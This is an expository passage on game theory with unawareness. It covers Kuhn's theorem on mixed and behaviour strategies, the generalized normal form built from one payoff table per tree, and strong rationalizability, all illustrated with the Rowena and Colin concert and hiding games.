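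Reaching is the more subjective notion. It describes what somebody who sees only tree T would expect from the strategies, as far as she can conceive of them, whereas occurring describes what happens. The two coincide in the most expressive tree, so ordinary game theory, which has only one tree, does not need the distinction.

Suppose Rowena's strategy is silence–B–M–S and Colin's is M–S. In T, she keeps silent and goes to B while he goes to S, and both get 0. In T', the imagined Rowena and Colin both go to S, for payoffs of 1 and 3. The profile therefore reaches the ending of T' in which they meet at S, which is the ending Colin expects if he is right about the imagined Rowena. But the ending that occurs in T' is the copy of the real one, the failed meeting from the first discussion of the game, with Rowena at B and Colin at S.

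Changing the last entry in Rowena's strategy from S to B does not change which nodes occur, but the profile now reaches a different ending in T'. Foo and Schipper prove that two strategies that always reach the same nodes also make the same nodes occur. This example shows why the converse fails.

Information sets can differ in the same way. Every profile reaches {v'}, because v' is the root of T'. But if Rowena tells Colin about M, his information set is {w}, and {v'} does not occur. No ending of T' occurs either, although every profile reaches exactly one of them.

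The two notions can even give entirely different information sets for the same player. In an example from Foo and Schipper, player 1 can go left, middle or right, and the smaller tree omits "middle". If she goes left, player 2 sees this but remains unaware of "middle". Suppose her strategy is to go left in the larger tree and right in the smaller one. In the smaller tree, the profile reaches player 2's information set after "right", so he would expect to move there. But player 1 actually goes left, so the information set that occurs is the one after "left".

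Strong rationalizability concerns what players expect, so it depends on which information sets their strategies reach. Self-confirming equilibrium depends instead on what actually happens in play, which a profile of partial strategies does not determine. For example, the pair B and B in T' is compatible both with Rowena keeping silent and with her telling Colin about M.

### Two ways of randomizing in an ordinary game

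With a mixed strategy, a player chooses a whole strategy at random, with a given probability for each, and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, she randomizes independently at each information set. Behaviour strategies are much easier to handle. In the concert game, a mixed strategy for Rowena takes 35 numbers to describe, since the 36 probabilities must sum to 1, while a behaviour strategy takes only 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6.

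A mixed strategy and a behaviour strategy are equivalent if they lead to each node with the same probability, whatever the other players do. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that in an ordinary game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Conversely, every behaviour strategy in such a game has an equivalent mixed strategy, which gives each pure strategy the product of the probabilities of its actions.

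The game in which Colin needs Rowena's car is an ordinary game, so we can use it to show what perfect recall contributes. Suppose Rowena's mixed strategy is to hand over the car and go to M with probability 1/2, and to keep it and go to B with probability 1/2. The equivalent behaviour strategy is to hand over the car with probability 1/2, then always go to M if she handed it over and to B if she kept it.

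Now suppose she forgets what she did with the car. Her two later nodes are then in one information set, so a behaviour strategy must give the same probability q of going to M at both. She hands over the car and goes to M with probability q/2. To match the mixed strategy, q must be 1, but then she never goes to B after keeping the car.

### What Kuhn's theorem means with many trees

Unawareness makes it harder to say who could be using a mixed strategy. Colin cannot randomize between M–B and S–S before play begins, because both include an instruction for a situation he cannot conceive of. After Rowena's silence, he can randomize only between B and S, his two T'-partial strategies.

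Rowena, however, can be uncertain about all of Colin's strategies. Suppose she thinks he is equally likely to go to B and leave once he has read the poster, or to go to S and stay despite having read it. Her belief is a probability distribution over his strategies, so it is a mixed strategy, although he could not have planned it. Foo and Schipper generally interpret mixed and behaviour strategies as other people's beliefs about a player rather than as something the player chooses.

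A mixed strategy σᵢ and a behaviour strategy βᵢ are equivalent if, for every profile of the other players' strategies, σᵢ and βᵢ both reach each node of every tree in the family with the same probability. Using this definition, Foo and Schipper prove that in every dynamic game with unawareness, if a player has perfect recall, each of her mixed strategies has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

Their proof follows the textbook proof for ordinary games. Let Sᵢ(n) be the set of player i's strategies that allow play to reach n, meaning that some strategies of the others would take it there. Let Sᵢ(n, a) be the set of those that also choose action a at hᵢ(n), and write σᵢ(S) for the total probability that the mixed strategy gives to a set S. The behaviour strategy is then

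βᵢ(hᵢ(n))(a) = σᵢ(Sᵢ(n, a)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(n)).

This is the conditional probability that she is following a strategy that chooses a, given that her own moves have allowed play to reach n. If the denominator is 0, any probabilities will do, such as equal ones.

### A conversion with numbers

Suppose Colin's friend holds the following belief about Rowena in the concert game:

| Probability | At r | At v | At w | At v' |
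|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | silence | B | M | B |
| 0.2 | silence | S | B | S |
| 0.2 | tell | S | M | B |

All three strategies allow r, so Rowena keeps silent with probability 0.8 and tells Colin with probability 0.2. Only the first two allow v, so if she keeps silent, she chooses B with probability 0.6/0.8 = 3/4 and S with probability 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Adding up the column for v would give 0.6 and 0.4, because it would include the S in the third strategy, in which she has already told Colin. Only the third strategy allows w, so there she goes to M with certainty.

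All three strategies allow v', the root of T'. The Rowena in T' therefore goes to B with probability 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 and to S with probability 0.2.

We can check the result by multiplying along each path, which gives the original probabilities. She keeps silent and goes to B with probability 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, keeps silent and goes to S with probability 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2, and tells Colin and goes to M with probability 0.2 × 1 = 0.2.

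Under the mixed strategy, the imagined Rowena goes to S whenever the real one keeps silent and goes to S, but the conversion to a behaviour strategy makes their choices independent. This loss of correlation does not affect equivalence, because equivalence compares the probability of each node separately and no path contains both v and v'.

### Why the conversion works in general

The formula defines probabilities at a node, but a behaviour strategy assigns them to an information set. A player can have the same information set at several nodes, some of them in different trees. For example, Colin's information set is {v'} at both v and v'. The proof must therefore show that the formula gives the same probabilities at all such nodes.

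Under perfect recall, if n' is in hᵢ(n), the paths to n and n' take the player through the same sequence of information sets, with the same action at each. A strategy of hers therefore allows n exactly when it allows n', so Sᵢ(n) = Sᵢ(n'). The probabilities at an information set sum to 1 because each strategy in Sᵢ(n) chooses exactly one action there.

The last step is to multiply. Let n₁, n₂, …, n_L be the nodes where player i moves on the way to n. The strategies that allow n₂ are those that allow n₁ and choose the action leading towards n₂, and so on along the path. If the other players' strategies allow n, the probability that the behaviour strategy reaches it is

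[σᵢ(Sᵢ(n₂)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(n₁))] × [σᵢ(Sᵢ(n₃)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(n₂))] × … × [σᵢ(Sᵢ(n)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(n_L))].

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves σᵢ(Sᵢ(n)) / σᵢ(Sᵢ(n₁)). All of player i's strategies allow her first move, so the denominator is 1. What remains is σᵢ(Sᵢ(n)), the probability that the mixed strategy reaches n. If the others' strategies do not allow n, both probabilities are 0. (If player i does not move before n, her strategy makes no difference.)

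The probabilities being multiplied may come from different trees. In Rowena's belief about Colin and the poster, the probability that he goes to B comes from his information set in T', and the probability that he then leaves comes from an information set in T. The product is 1/2 × 1 = 1/2, as it should be.

A T-partial game is itself a dynamic game with unawareness, so the theorem also holds for T-partial strategies. In a least expressive tree, the theorem is Kuhn's theorem for an ordinary game. Each node and information set also occurs with the same probability under equivalent strategies, because what happens in the most expressive tree determines what occurs in the other trees.

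### When a player invents her own past

In March 2025, Foo and Schipper stated the theorem for games that satisfy generalized reflexivity, the condition on information sets in the 2013 model. Their 2026 revision replaces generalized reflexivity with the stronger condition of nondelusion and gives an example to show why.

In the example, player 1 can go left, middle or right. After "middle", player 2 chooses a or b, and if he chooses b, he moves again, choosing a' or b'. After "right", he chooses only between a' and b'. Player 2 is unaware of "right", so if player 1 goes right, he falsely believes that she went to the middle and remembers having chosen b. He has forgotten nothing, but he can imagine no other way of reaching this decision.

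Suppose player 2 mixes equally between two strategies, one that plays a and a' and one that plays b and b'. After "middle" and b, he must be following the strategy with b and b', so the formula gives a' probability 0. After "right", he could be following either strategy, so the formula gives a' probability 1/2. He has the same information set in both cases, so no single probability of a' can match the mixed strategy in both.

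The game nevertheless satisfies perfect recall as stated in condition I6. I6 requires that whatever a player has done also occurs on the path to every node she considers possible. It does not require the converse, that she has done everything she does on those paths. Nondelusion supplies the converse, so the proof can rely on her actual experience being the same as her experience on those paths. Schipper's 2021 work on self-confirming equilibrium, which invokes the theorem, also used the weaker condition.

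### The converse, and actions taken by accident

Kuhn also proved the converse for ordinary games in which players always have at least two actions: if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy, the game has perfect recall. This converse, which most textbooks omit, is false under unawareness.

Foo and Schipper describe a single player who is aware of only two of the four actions physically possible at her first move. Either of the other two would lead to a second move, where she would be aware of both these actions but would not know which she had taken. This violates perfect recall. But she cannot choose an action she is unaware of, so she never reaches the second move, and every mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy.

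Foo and Schipper recover the converse by requiring each player's awareness to stay constant along every path. Some players can still be less aware than others, but no player can become more aware between one move and the next. The concert game meets this requirement because Colin moves only once on each path and Rowena is aware of everything throughout, whereas the story with the poster does not meet it.

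These results also assume that nobody takes an action she is unaware of, though in real life people do. Foo and Schipper mention a fighter pilot who presses the wrong button in a dogfight and never notices, and a writer who sets off an unknown keyboard shortcut while typing. Suppose a player is aware only of going left at her first move but may go right by accident, and then moves again believing she went left. A mixed strategy could have her go left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice with probability 1/2. No behaviour strategy can match it, because she has the same information set after either first move. Foo and Schipper leave such accidents to future research because they want a benchmark of rational play, and a person can intentionally choose only among options she can conceive of.

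## Building the normal form: one payoff table for each tree

To turn an ordinary game tree into a payoff table, we list each player's strategies, follow every combination of them to an ending, and record the payoffs. With unawareness, a single table is not enough because it may contain strategies that a player cannot conceive of. In the concert game, for example, Colin cannot conceive of M if Rowena stays silent, but a single table would still have a row for it. The generalized normal form therefore has a separate table for each tree, whose rows and columns are the strategies that someone who sees that tree can conceive of.

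### The definition

Let I be the set of players and Sᵢᵀ the set of player i's T-partial strategies, which cover her information sets in T and in the trees T leads to. Let Sᵀ be the set of profiles with one such strategy for each player. The generalized normal form consists of I and, for every tree T in the family, each player's strategy set Sᵢᵀ and payoff function uᵢᵀ.

The payoff uᵢᵀ(s) is what player i gets at the ending of T that the profile s reaches. The same profile also reaches an ending in every tree that T leads to, but those endings do not affect uᵢᵀ(s). A profile in Sᵀ always reaches an ending of T, even if some player moves in T without having an information set there, because her T-partial strategy also covers the less expressive trees.

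Heifetz and colleagues gave this definition in May 2009 because they wanted to know whether one could solve a game with unawareness from its tables. The normal form later became the subject of a separate paper, whose first version is dated February 2011. Meier and Schipper co-wrote the March 2024 version. Schipper is the sole author of the current version, from April 2026, and writes that it would not exist without Meier and Heifetz.

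The definition has barely changed in that time. The 2009 version allowed chance moves, so uᵢᵀ was an expected payoff. Schipper leaves chance out and notes that one can treat chance as another player who is indifferent among all endings. The later versions also drop a clause that gave an empty set of strategies to any player who never moves in T or in the trees it leads to. Taken literally, that clause would leave the table for T with no cells, because a profile includes a strategy for every player. Such a player should have exactly one strategy, which contains no actions.

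### The tables of the hiding game

To illustrate the definition, Heifetz and colleagues keep the trees of the concert game but change the payoffs. In this hiding game, T' has the following table:

| **T'** | Colin: B | Colin: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: S** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Colin no longer cares about meeting Rowena here. He gets 1 at B and 0 at S, whichever of the two concerts she attends.

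In T, Rowena can also go to M after keeping silent. If she does, she gets 4 and Colin gets 0 when he is at B, and she gets 2 and he gets 3 when he is at S. If she has told him about M, he can go there too. He then gets 4 and she gets 0 if she is at B or S, and he gets 6 and she gets 2 if she is also at M. M is therefore Rowena's best concert whatever Colin does, and his best once he knows about it. But she has a reason to hide M from him, because when she is there she gets 4 if he is at B and only 2 if he is at M.

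The table for T has 36 rows and 6 columns, or 216 cells. Many of its rows are identical, because the payoffs in T do not depend on what Rowena would have done at a node she does not reach, or on what the imagined Rowena does in T'. The 36 rows form six groups of six. In the column headings, Colin's action after Rowena tells him comes first and his action in T' second:

| **T** | B–B | B–S | S–B | S–S | M–B | M–S |
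|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Silence, then B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Silence, then S** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Silence, then M** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 3 | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |
| **Tell, then B** | 3, 1 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Tell, then S** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **Tell, then M** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 2, 6 | 2, 6 |

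For example, if Rowena keeps silent and goes to M while Colin's strategy is M–B, he goes to B and the payoffs are 4 and 0. Only the second letter of his strategy matters in the silence rows, and only the first in the telling rows.

The May 2009 paper prints all 36 rows, with an error in column M–B. In five of the six rows where Rowena keeps silent and goes to S, the payoffs appear as 1 and 0 instead of 0 and 1. The printed payoffs would be correct if Colin went to S, but under M–B he goes to B. The six rows differ only in what Rowena would do after telling him or in T', so their payoffs must be the same. The misprints do not change the solution, because Rowena would do better at M whether her payoff here is 0 or 1.

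Each row of the upper table corresponds to the row of the lower table that we get by keeping only Rowena's action in T'. Suppose Rowena keeps silent and goes to M, the imagined Rowena goes to B, and Colin's strategy is M–B. The upper table gives the actual payoffs, 4 and 0. In the lower table, the same strategies become B and B, with payoffs of 3 and 1, which is what Colin expects if he is right about the imagined Rowena.

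The six rows in a group are interchangeable only within the upper table. In the lower table, three of them become B and three become S, so replacing each group with a single row would lose the link between the tables. Rowena's 12 plans of action preserve this link because each one covers both trees.

### Normal-form information sets

The tables do not yet show what a player knows when she moves. For an information set h in tree T, the corresponding normal-form information set is Sᵀ(h), the set of T-partial strategy profiles that reach h. The hiding game has four of them:

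| Information set | Whose it is | Normal-form information set | Number of profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| {r}, in T | Rowena's | The whole upper table | 216 |
| {v}, in T | Rowena's | The silence rows of the upper table | 108 |
| {w}, in T | Both players' | The telling rows of the upper table | 108 |
| {v'}, in T' | Both players' | The whole lower table | 4 |

Each of these sets combines some of a player's own strategies with some of her opponent's. When Colin is at w, for example, he knows that Rowena's strategy is one of the 18 in which she tells him about M.

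In the ordinary version of the game, which Schipper sets out for comparison, it is correct to give Colin the silence rows after Rowena's silence. In that version, Colin knows about M but can go there only if Rowena makes it available to him. The game has one table, with 18 rows and 6 columns. If Rowena does not make M available, Colin knows that her strategy is in one of nine rows, and that in three of them she goes to M herself.

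In the hiding game, his information set after her silence is {v'}, at the root of T'. All four pairs of T'-partial strategies reach it, so his normal-form information set is the whole lower table. Using the silence rows instead would imply that he knows Rowena could have spoken and may be at M. He would then also have a reason to go to S, where he gets 3 if she is at M. He has no such reason in the lower table, where B is always better for him.

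### When everyone moves at once

The model includes games in which everyone moves once, at the same time, because several players may move at the same node. Each tree in such a game has a single decision node, so the conditions on a player's later moves, such as perfect recall, hold automatically.

We can turn the hiding game into such a game by removing Rowena's opening choice, so that she cannot tell Colin about M. The lower table stays the same, and the upper one becomes:

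| **T** | Colin: B | Colin: S |
|---|---|---|
| **Rowena: B** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Rowena: S** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Rowena: M** | 4, 0 | 2, 3 |

Rowena has six strategies because she also needs an action in T', and each row represents two of them. Colin has only two strategies because he has a single information set, which lies in T' even though he also moves in T. The columns come from the actions he has at his information sets, so the upper table would have no column for Colin at M even if the tree gave him a branch for it.

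In a game of this kind, every profile reaches the only decision node of each tree, so every normal-form information set is an entire table. The set represents the player's awareness and contains no information about what the others have chosen. Schipper lists frameworks by Meier and Schipper, Feinberg, Sadzik and Perea that model such games directly, without starting from trees.

### Does the normal form contain everything that matters?

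Even without unawareness, game theorists disagree about whether a table can replace a tree. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who described the conversion in 1944, thought it lost nothing important. Reinhard Selten objected that some strategies that look reasonable in a table rely on threats that a rational player would not carry out once called on to do so.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, asked which Nash equilibria are self-enforcing. They proposed backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance as necessary conditions. Invariance means that the solution should depend only on the reduced normal form, the table that remains after we merge strategies that always give everyone the same payoffs. For example, a tree in which a player chooses between stopping, going left and going right has the same reduced table as a tree in which she first decides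 whether to stop and then, if she continues, chooses left or right. Kohlberg and Mertens argued that the normal form contains all strategically relevant information, and they proved that every game has a set of equilibria that satisfies all three conditions.

Their approach is still in use. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) starts from axioms that include two forms of invariance. It shows that, apart from exceptional cases, any solution concept satisfying the axioms can select only outcomes that are stable under Mertens's later definition.

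The best argument for the table is that solutions defined on trees can differ between trees that describe the same problem. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms* that an equilibrium may pass a test based on backward induction in one such tree and fail it in another. They also cite van Damme's 1984 result that a proper equilibrium, which is defined on the table alone, leads to an equilibrium consistent with backward induction in every tree that has that table.

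Their own result, however, counts against the table. Suppose player 1 can stop or continue, then player 2 can stop or continue, and finally player 1 can stop or continue again. There are four endings, e1 to e4. Player 1's two strategies that stop immediately are equivalent, so the reduced table has three rows. It lists endings instead of payoffs, so that no two results coincide by accident:

| | Player 2 stops | Player 2 continues |
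|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 stops at once** | e1 | e1 |
| **Player 1 continues, then stops** | e2 | e3 |
| **Player 1 continues twice** | e2 | e4 |

No tree has exactly this table as its normal form. With three strategies, player 1 can have only one decision node, because two nodes with at least two actions each would give him at least four strategies. Player 2 also has only one node. If player 1 moves first, there are four endings only if two of his three actions end the game. Two rows would then each have the same ending throughout, but only one does. If player 2 moves first, one of her two actions must end the game, so one column would have the same ending throughout, but neither does. To recover the original tree, we would have to know which strategies were merged.

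Trees with the same reduced table can have different information sets. Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993), in *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, identified a property of information sets, strategic independence, that the table does capture. They used it to define normal-form information sets without reference to any particular tree. Swinkels, Mailath and Samuelson (1994), in *Normal Form Structures in Extensive Form Games*, described these information sets as situations in which a player can decide as if she knew that her opponents had chosen from a particular subset of their strategies. They also gave a condition for when a single tree can provide that knowledge in every such situation.

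In the ordinary version of the hiding game, for example, for any two of Colin's strategies there is a third that matches one of them when Rowena makes M available and the other when she does not. He can therefore choose his action for each case separately, as if he knew which case he was in.

Heifetz and colleagues, and later Schipper, use the term "normal-form information set" more narrowly, only for sets that come from the information sets of a given game with unawareness.

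### What the tables keep and what they lose

The broader definition would give the wrong answer in the hiding game. Colin has six strategies in the upper table, one for each combination of his three actions in the telling rows and his two actions in the silence rows. By the reasoning that works in the ordinary game, the silence rows would therefore count as one of his normal-form information sets, even though he never has that information.

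After we merge identical rows, the upper table has the same payoffs as the table of the ordinary game, so we cannot tell from it whether Colin is unaware of M after Rowena's silence or knows about M but cannot reach it. Schipper concludes that normal-form information sets must also record awareness, and that awareness depends on the tree.

The tables preserve the payoffs of every strategy profile in every tree. If the normal-form information sets are marked, the tables also show which of the opponents' strategies are still possible when a player moves. This information is enough to solve the game by removing dominated strategies.

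The tables leave out the timing of moves, since a row such as "silence, then M" combines two moves into one choice. Some of the order is still visible in the marked sets, because Rowena's sets for v and w lie inside her set for r, where she moves first. But Colin's two sets lie in different tables, so neither contains the other.

In ordinary game theory, one can treat the normal form as a new game in which the players choose strategies simultaneously. This doesn't work in the hiding game, because Rowena's choice of row determines which table Colin sees. In a simultaneous-move game with unawareness, his table is fixed before anyone chooses.

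A lower table means that somebody is unaware of something, but we cannot always tell who from the payoffs. Suppose a third player, Clara, joins the simultaneous-move version. She also chooses between B and S, and her choice affects only her own payoff. In one game Colin is unaware of M and Clara is aware of it, and in the other their awareness is reversed. Colin has two strategies in the first game and four in the second, where he has an information set in each tree. But once we merge the strategies that give the same payoffs within each table, the two games have identical tables. Colin still behaves differently in them. If he is unaware of M, he chooses B, and Rowena gets 4 by choosing M. If he is aware of M, he expects her to choose it and chooses S, which gives him 3 and her 2.

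## Solving the game by removing dominated strategies

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper solve dynamic games with unawareness by strong rationalizability, which David Pearce introduced for ordinary games in 1984. The procedure starts from all strategies and repeatedly discards those that no reasonable belief can justify. One can apply it to the trees, by determining what each player may believe at each information set, or to the payoff tables, by deleting dominated strategies. Both methods leave the same strategies after every round.

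### Beliefs and rationality at an information set

A belief system bᵢ gives player i a belief bᵢ(h) at each of her information sets h. If h lies in tree T, this belief is a probability distribution over the other players' T-partial strategies. With several opponents, she may think that their strategies are correlated. A belief system must satisfy two conditions:

- At h, she gives probability 1 to strategies of the others that allow play to reach h.
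- If h comes before another of her information sets, h', in the same tree, she derives her belief at h' from her belief at h by conditioning on what the others must have done for play to reach h'. If she had given this probability 0, she may form any new belief that meets the first condition.

The second condition applies only within a tree. In the poster story, Colin's belief when he sets out is only about what Rowena does in T'. Once he has read about M, he forms a new belief about her strategies in T rather than updating the old one.

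Player i's strategy is rational at h, given bᵢ, if she cannot raise her expected payoff by changing her actions at h and at later information sets. If her own strategy prevents play from reaching h, it counts as rational there whatever it specifies. She calculates her expected payoff using the tree she sees. If Rowena stays silent, Colin uses the payoffs of T', although he will receive those of T.

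In 2009, Heifetz and colleagues preferred a slightly different test. It checks at every information set, including those that the player's own strategy rules out, whether she could gain by changing only her action there. This test may leave fewer strategies, but it leaves the same plans of action. In the game where Colin needs Rowena's car, for example, a strategy in which she keeps the car and goes to Bach passes the usual test whatever she would have done after handing it over. It passes the stricter test only if she would then have gone to Mozart.

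### Strong rationalizability, round by round

Let Bᵢ¹ be the set of all player i's belief systems. Round k keeps the strategies that at least one permitted belief system can justify:

Sᵢᵏ = {sᵢ : for some bᵢ in Bᵢᵏ, sᵢ is rational at every information set of player i}.

Let S₋ᵢᵏ be the set of profiles of the other players' strategies that survive round k. The next round then restricts beliefs:

Bᵢᵏ⁺¹ = {bᵢ in Bᵢᵏ : at every h that some profile in S₋ᵢᵏ allows, bᵢ(h) gives probability 1 to S₋ᵢᵏ}.

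If h lies in a smaller tree, bᵢ(h) concerns only the parts of these strategies that belong to that tree's partial game. The strongly rationalizable strategies are those that survive every round.

Sometimes no strategy left after round k could have led play to h. Round k + 1 then adds no restriction at h, but the restrictions from earlier rounds still apply, because Bᵢᵏ⁺¹ is a subset of Bᵢᵏ. A surprised player therefore credits her opponents with as much rationality as their moves allow, which game theorists call the best rationalization principle. Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Rationality Orderings and the Best Rationalization Principle*, formalized it by ranking strategies according to their degree of rationality. A strategy is rational to at least degree k + 1 if it is a best reply to a belief that reflects at least k degrees of rationality.

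Pearce defined the procedure as a way of deleting strategies. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, showed that it amounts to restricting how players update their beliefs, with all players using the same hierarchy of hypotheses. He also proved that in almost all games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move, it gives the same course of play as backward induction.

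In the game with the car, forward induction takes four rounds. In round one, Colin keeps only strategies that take him to M if he gets the car, and Rowena drops strategies in which she goes to M without him. In round two, she drops strategies in which she keeps the car and goes to S. In round three, Rowena's only remaining strategies in which she keeps the car take her to B, so Colin keeps only strategies that take him to B if he does not get the car. In round four, Rowena drops strategies in which she gives Colin the car.

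When Colin is unaware of M, the step in round three is impossible, so the procedure stops after round two and leaves him with both B and S.

Heifetz and colleagues chose strong rationalizability because, unlike backward induction, it leads a player to consider why another player made him aware of something. They find it implausible that Colin, once Rowena has told him about M, would dismiss his discovery as an accident. He should ask what she hoped to gain, reinterpret her earlier behaviour and use the answer to predict her next move.

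At least one strategy for each player survives in every finite game. If round k permits some belief system, the player can use condition I3 to find a best plan for those beliefs by working backwards through the tree she sees, so Sᵢᵏ is not empty.

We also need a belief system for round k + 1. At each information set, the player's belief gives positive probability to every profile that allows that set and survives the latest round in which any such profile survives. A profile that allows an information set also allows those before it, so these beliefs can satisfy the conditioning rule. The sets of surviving strategies are finite and can only shrink, so after some round no more strategies are eliminated, and the remaining sets are not empty.

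### Dominance across tables

Beliefs become cumbersome when there are several opponents. If three opponents have six strategies each, a belief must assign probabilities to 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. To test whether one of her own six strategies is dominated, a player only has to look for a mixture of those six that dominates it. Schipper gives this difference as a practical reason for working with the tables.

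Ordinary strict dominance removes too little, as Colin's strategy B–B in the hiding game shows. With this strategy, he goes to B even after Rowena has told him about M. This is a mistake, but it doesn't affect his payoff if she keeps silent. If she keeps silent and goes to B herself, B–B gives him 1, his highest payoff in that row. No other strategy or mixture gives him more there, so none strictly dominates B–B in the whole upper table.

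Conditional dominance compares a player's strategies within one of her normal-form information sets. Each of these sets contains the strategy profiles that reach one of her information sets. In the telling rows, Colin gets 4 or 6 from M but at most 3 from B or S. M–B therefore strictly dominates B–B conditional on those rows, which eliminates B–B.

With several tables, a second rule is necessary. If a player's partial strategy is dominated in a lower table, we remove it there and also remove every strategy in the richer tables that contains it. Write [s̃ᵢ] for the partial strategy s̃ᵢ together with all the strategies that contain it. For Colin's partial strategy S in T',

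[S] = {S, B–S, S–S, M–S}.

If S is dominated in the lower table, all four go.

The full definition covers both rules. Take a strategy sᵢ in the table for T, and let T' be either T itself or a tree that T leads to. Let s̃ᵢ be the part of sᵢ that belongs to the T'-partial game, and let u be player i's payoff in the table for T'. Then sᵢ is conditionally strictly dominated if, for some such T', player i has a normal-form information set X in that table and a mixture σᵢ of her remaining strategies in X for which

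u(σᵢ, s₋ᵢ) > u(s̃ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

for every remaining profile s₋ᵢ of the others in X. At least one such profile must remain. Each round removes everything that is dominated at that point, in all the tables, before the next round begins.

The rule across tables represents what a more aware player can work out about a less aware one. Rowena sees both tables and knows that after her silence Colin will look only at the lower one and reject S, even if S might be sensible for him if he knew everything she knows. But removing a strategy from the upper table does not by itself remove anything from the lower one, because someone who sees only T' cannot follow reasoning about M.

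### The solution of the hiding game

Round one leaves Colin with a single strategy, M–B. In the rows where he is told of M, M is his best action, which eliminates every strategy that has him choose another action there. In the lower table, B strictly dominates S, which eliminates S and therefore also M–S.

The upper table alone would not have been enough to remove M–S. In the telling rows, M–S gives Colin the same payoffs as M–B, and the silence rows are not one of his normal-form information sets.

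Rowena's best concert is M, whether she keeps silent or tells Colin. This leaves 12 of her 36 strategies, all of which take her to M. She keeps silent in six and tells him in the other six. In the lower table she may still choose B or S, because S is her best reply if Colin goes to S.

In round two, Rowena can expect Colin to play M–B. Silence followed by M then gives her 4, while telling followed by M gives her 2, so all the telling strategies are eliminated. In the lower table, the imagined Rowena expects Colin to play B, so B gives her 3 and S gives her 0. This eliminates S from the lower table and every strategy containing S from the upper table.

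| | Rowena, upper table | Rowena, lower table | Colin, upper table | Colin, lower table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | All 36 strategies | B, S | All 6 strategies | B, S |
| **After round one** | silence–M–any–any, tell–any–M–any | B, S | M–B | B |
| **After round two** | silence–M–any–B | B | M–B | B |

("Any" stands for an arbitrary action at that information set.) Nothing changes after this. Rowena's three remaining strategies differ only in what she would have done after telling Colin, so they belong to the same plan of action.

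Rowena hides M, goes there alone and gets 4. Colin goes to B expecting to meet her and receive 1, but he gets 0. If she had told him about M, he would have received 6.

This result depends on the rule across tables. If M–S had stayed in the upper table, Rowena could have believed that Colin would go to S after her silence. Silence and telling would then both have given her 2, so the telling strategies would have survived.

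In May 2009, Heifetz and colleagues needed a third round to reach the same solution. They kept the six strategies that involve telling through round two, although telling is already worse than silence once M–B is Colin's only remaining strategy. Schipper removes them in round two in his 2026 text.

Suppose Rowena told Colin about M anyway. None of her strategies that survive round two include telling him, but six that survive round one do, and in all six she goes to M. Colin would therefore still think she is rational and expect her to go to M. He would conclude only that she had doubted his rationality, since telling him is a mistake if she is sure he will choose rationally.

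### The same payoffs when Colin knows about M

In the ordinary version of the hiding game, Colin knows about M but can go there only if Rowena makes it available. Each of his strategy names gives his action if M is available, then his action if it is not.

In round one, Rowena again keeps only strategies that take her to M. Colin keeps M–B and M–S, so he goes to M if he can. If he can't, B is sensible if he thinks Rowena is at B or S, and S is sensible if he thinks she is at M.

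Schipper reports that the procedure ends here, with both of Colin's strategies intact, but the game's payoffs imply one more elimination. In round two, Colin must believe that Rowena uses a strategy that survived round one, all of which take her to M. If M is unavailable to him, S gives him 3 and B gives him 0, so M–B is eliminated and only M–S remains. Schipper relies on the same comparison when discussing weak dominance, where he notes that M–S does better than M–B once Rowena's other concerts are eliminated.

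From round three on, Rowena expects Colin to play M–S. If she withholds M, she goes there alone while Colin goes to S, and she gets 2. If she makes M available, they meet there, and she also gets 2. She is indifferent, so both options survive. In 2009, Heifetz and colleagues gave a wider prediction for this game, in which Rowena might also withhold M and go to B. That prediction cannot be right, because M strictly dominates B for her.

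The correction changes how many strategies Colin has left, but the contrast with unawareness still holds for the outcomes:

| | Colin knows about M but may be unable to go | Colin is unaware of M unless told |
|---|---|---|
| **Concert game** | One outcome, with payoffs 3, 1 | Three outcomes, with payoffs 3, 1; 2, 6; and 0, 0 |
| **Hiding game's payoffs** | Two outcomes, with payoffs 2, 3 and 2, 6 | One outcome, with payoffs 4, 0 |

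Neither unawareness nor unavailability always gives the sharper prediction. Knowing about M helps Colin infer where Rowena is going in both games, but with the hiding game's payoffs the inference leads him to S, so she does not get the 2 she would gain by keeping him unaware.

### Why beliefs and dominance give the same answer

Schipper's Theorem 1 states that the agreement between the two methods in the hiding game is general. Let Uᵢᵏ be the set of player i's full strategies that remain after k rounds of removing conditionally strictly dominated strategies. In every finite dynamic game with unawareness,

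Uᵢᵏ = Sᵢᵏ for every k ≥ 1.

The two procedures therefore give the same result after each round as well as at the end. Schipper assumes that the most expressive tree leads to every other tree, so that its table lists the players' full strategies.

The proof relies on Lemma 3 of Pearce's 1984 paper: a strategy is a best reply to some belief about the others exactly when no mixture strictly dominates it. It is easy to show that a dominated strategy is never a best reply, since a mixture that does better against every profile also does better on average, whatever the probabilities. The lemma also guarantees that every undominated strategy is a best reply to some belief.

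In the concert game, for example, going to M after silence gives Rowena 0 and is strictly dominated by a coin toss between B and S. No belief makes M a best reply, because the better of B and S always gives her an expected payoff of at least 3/4.

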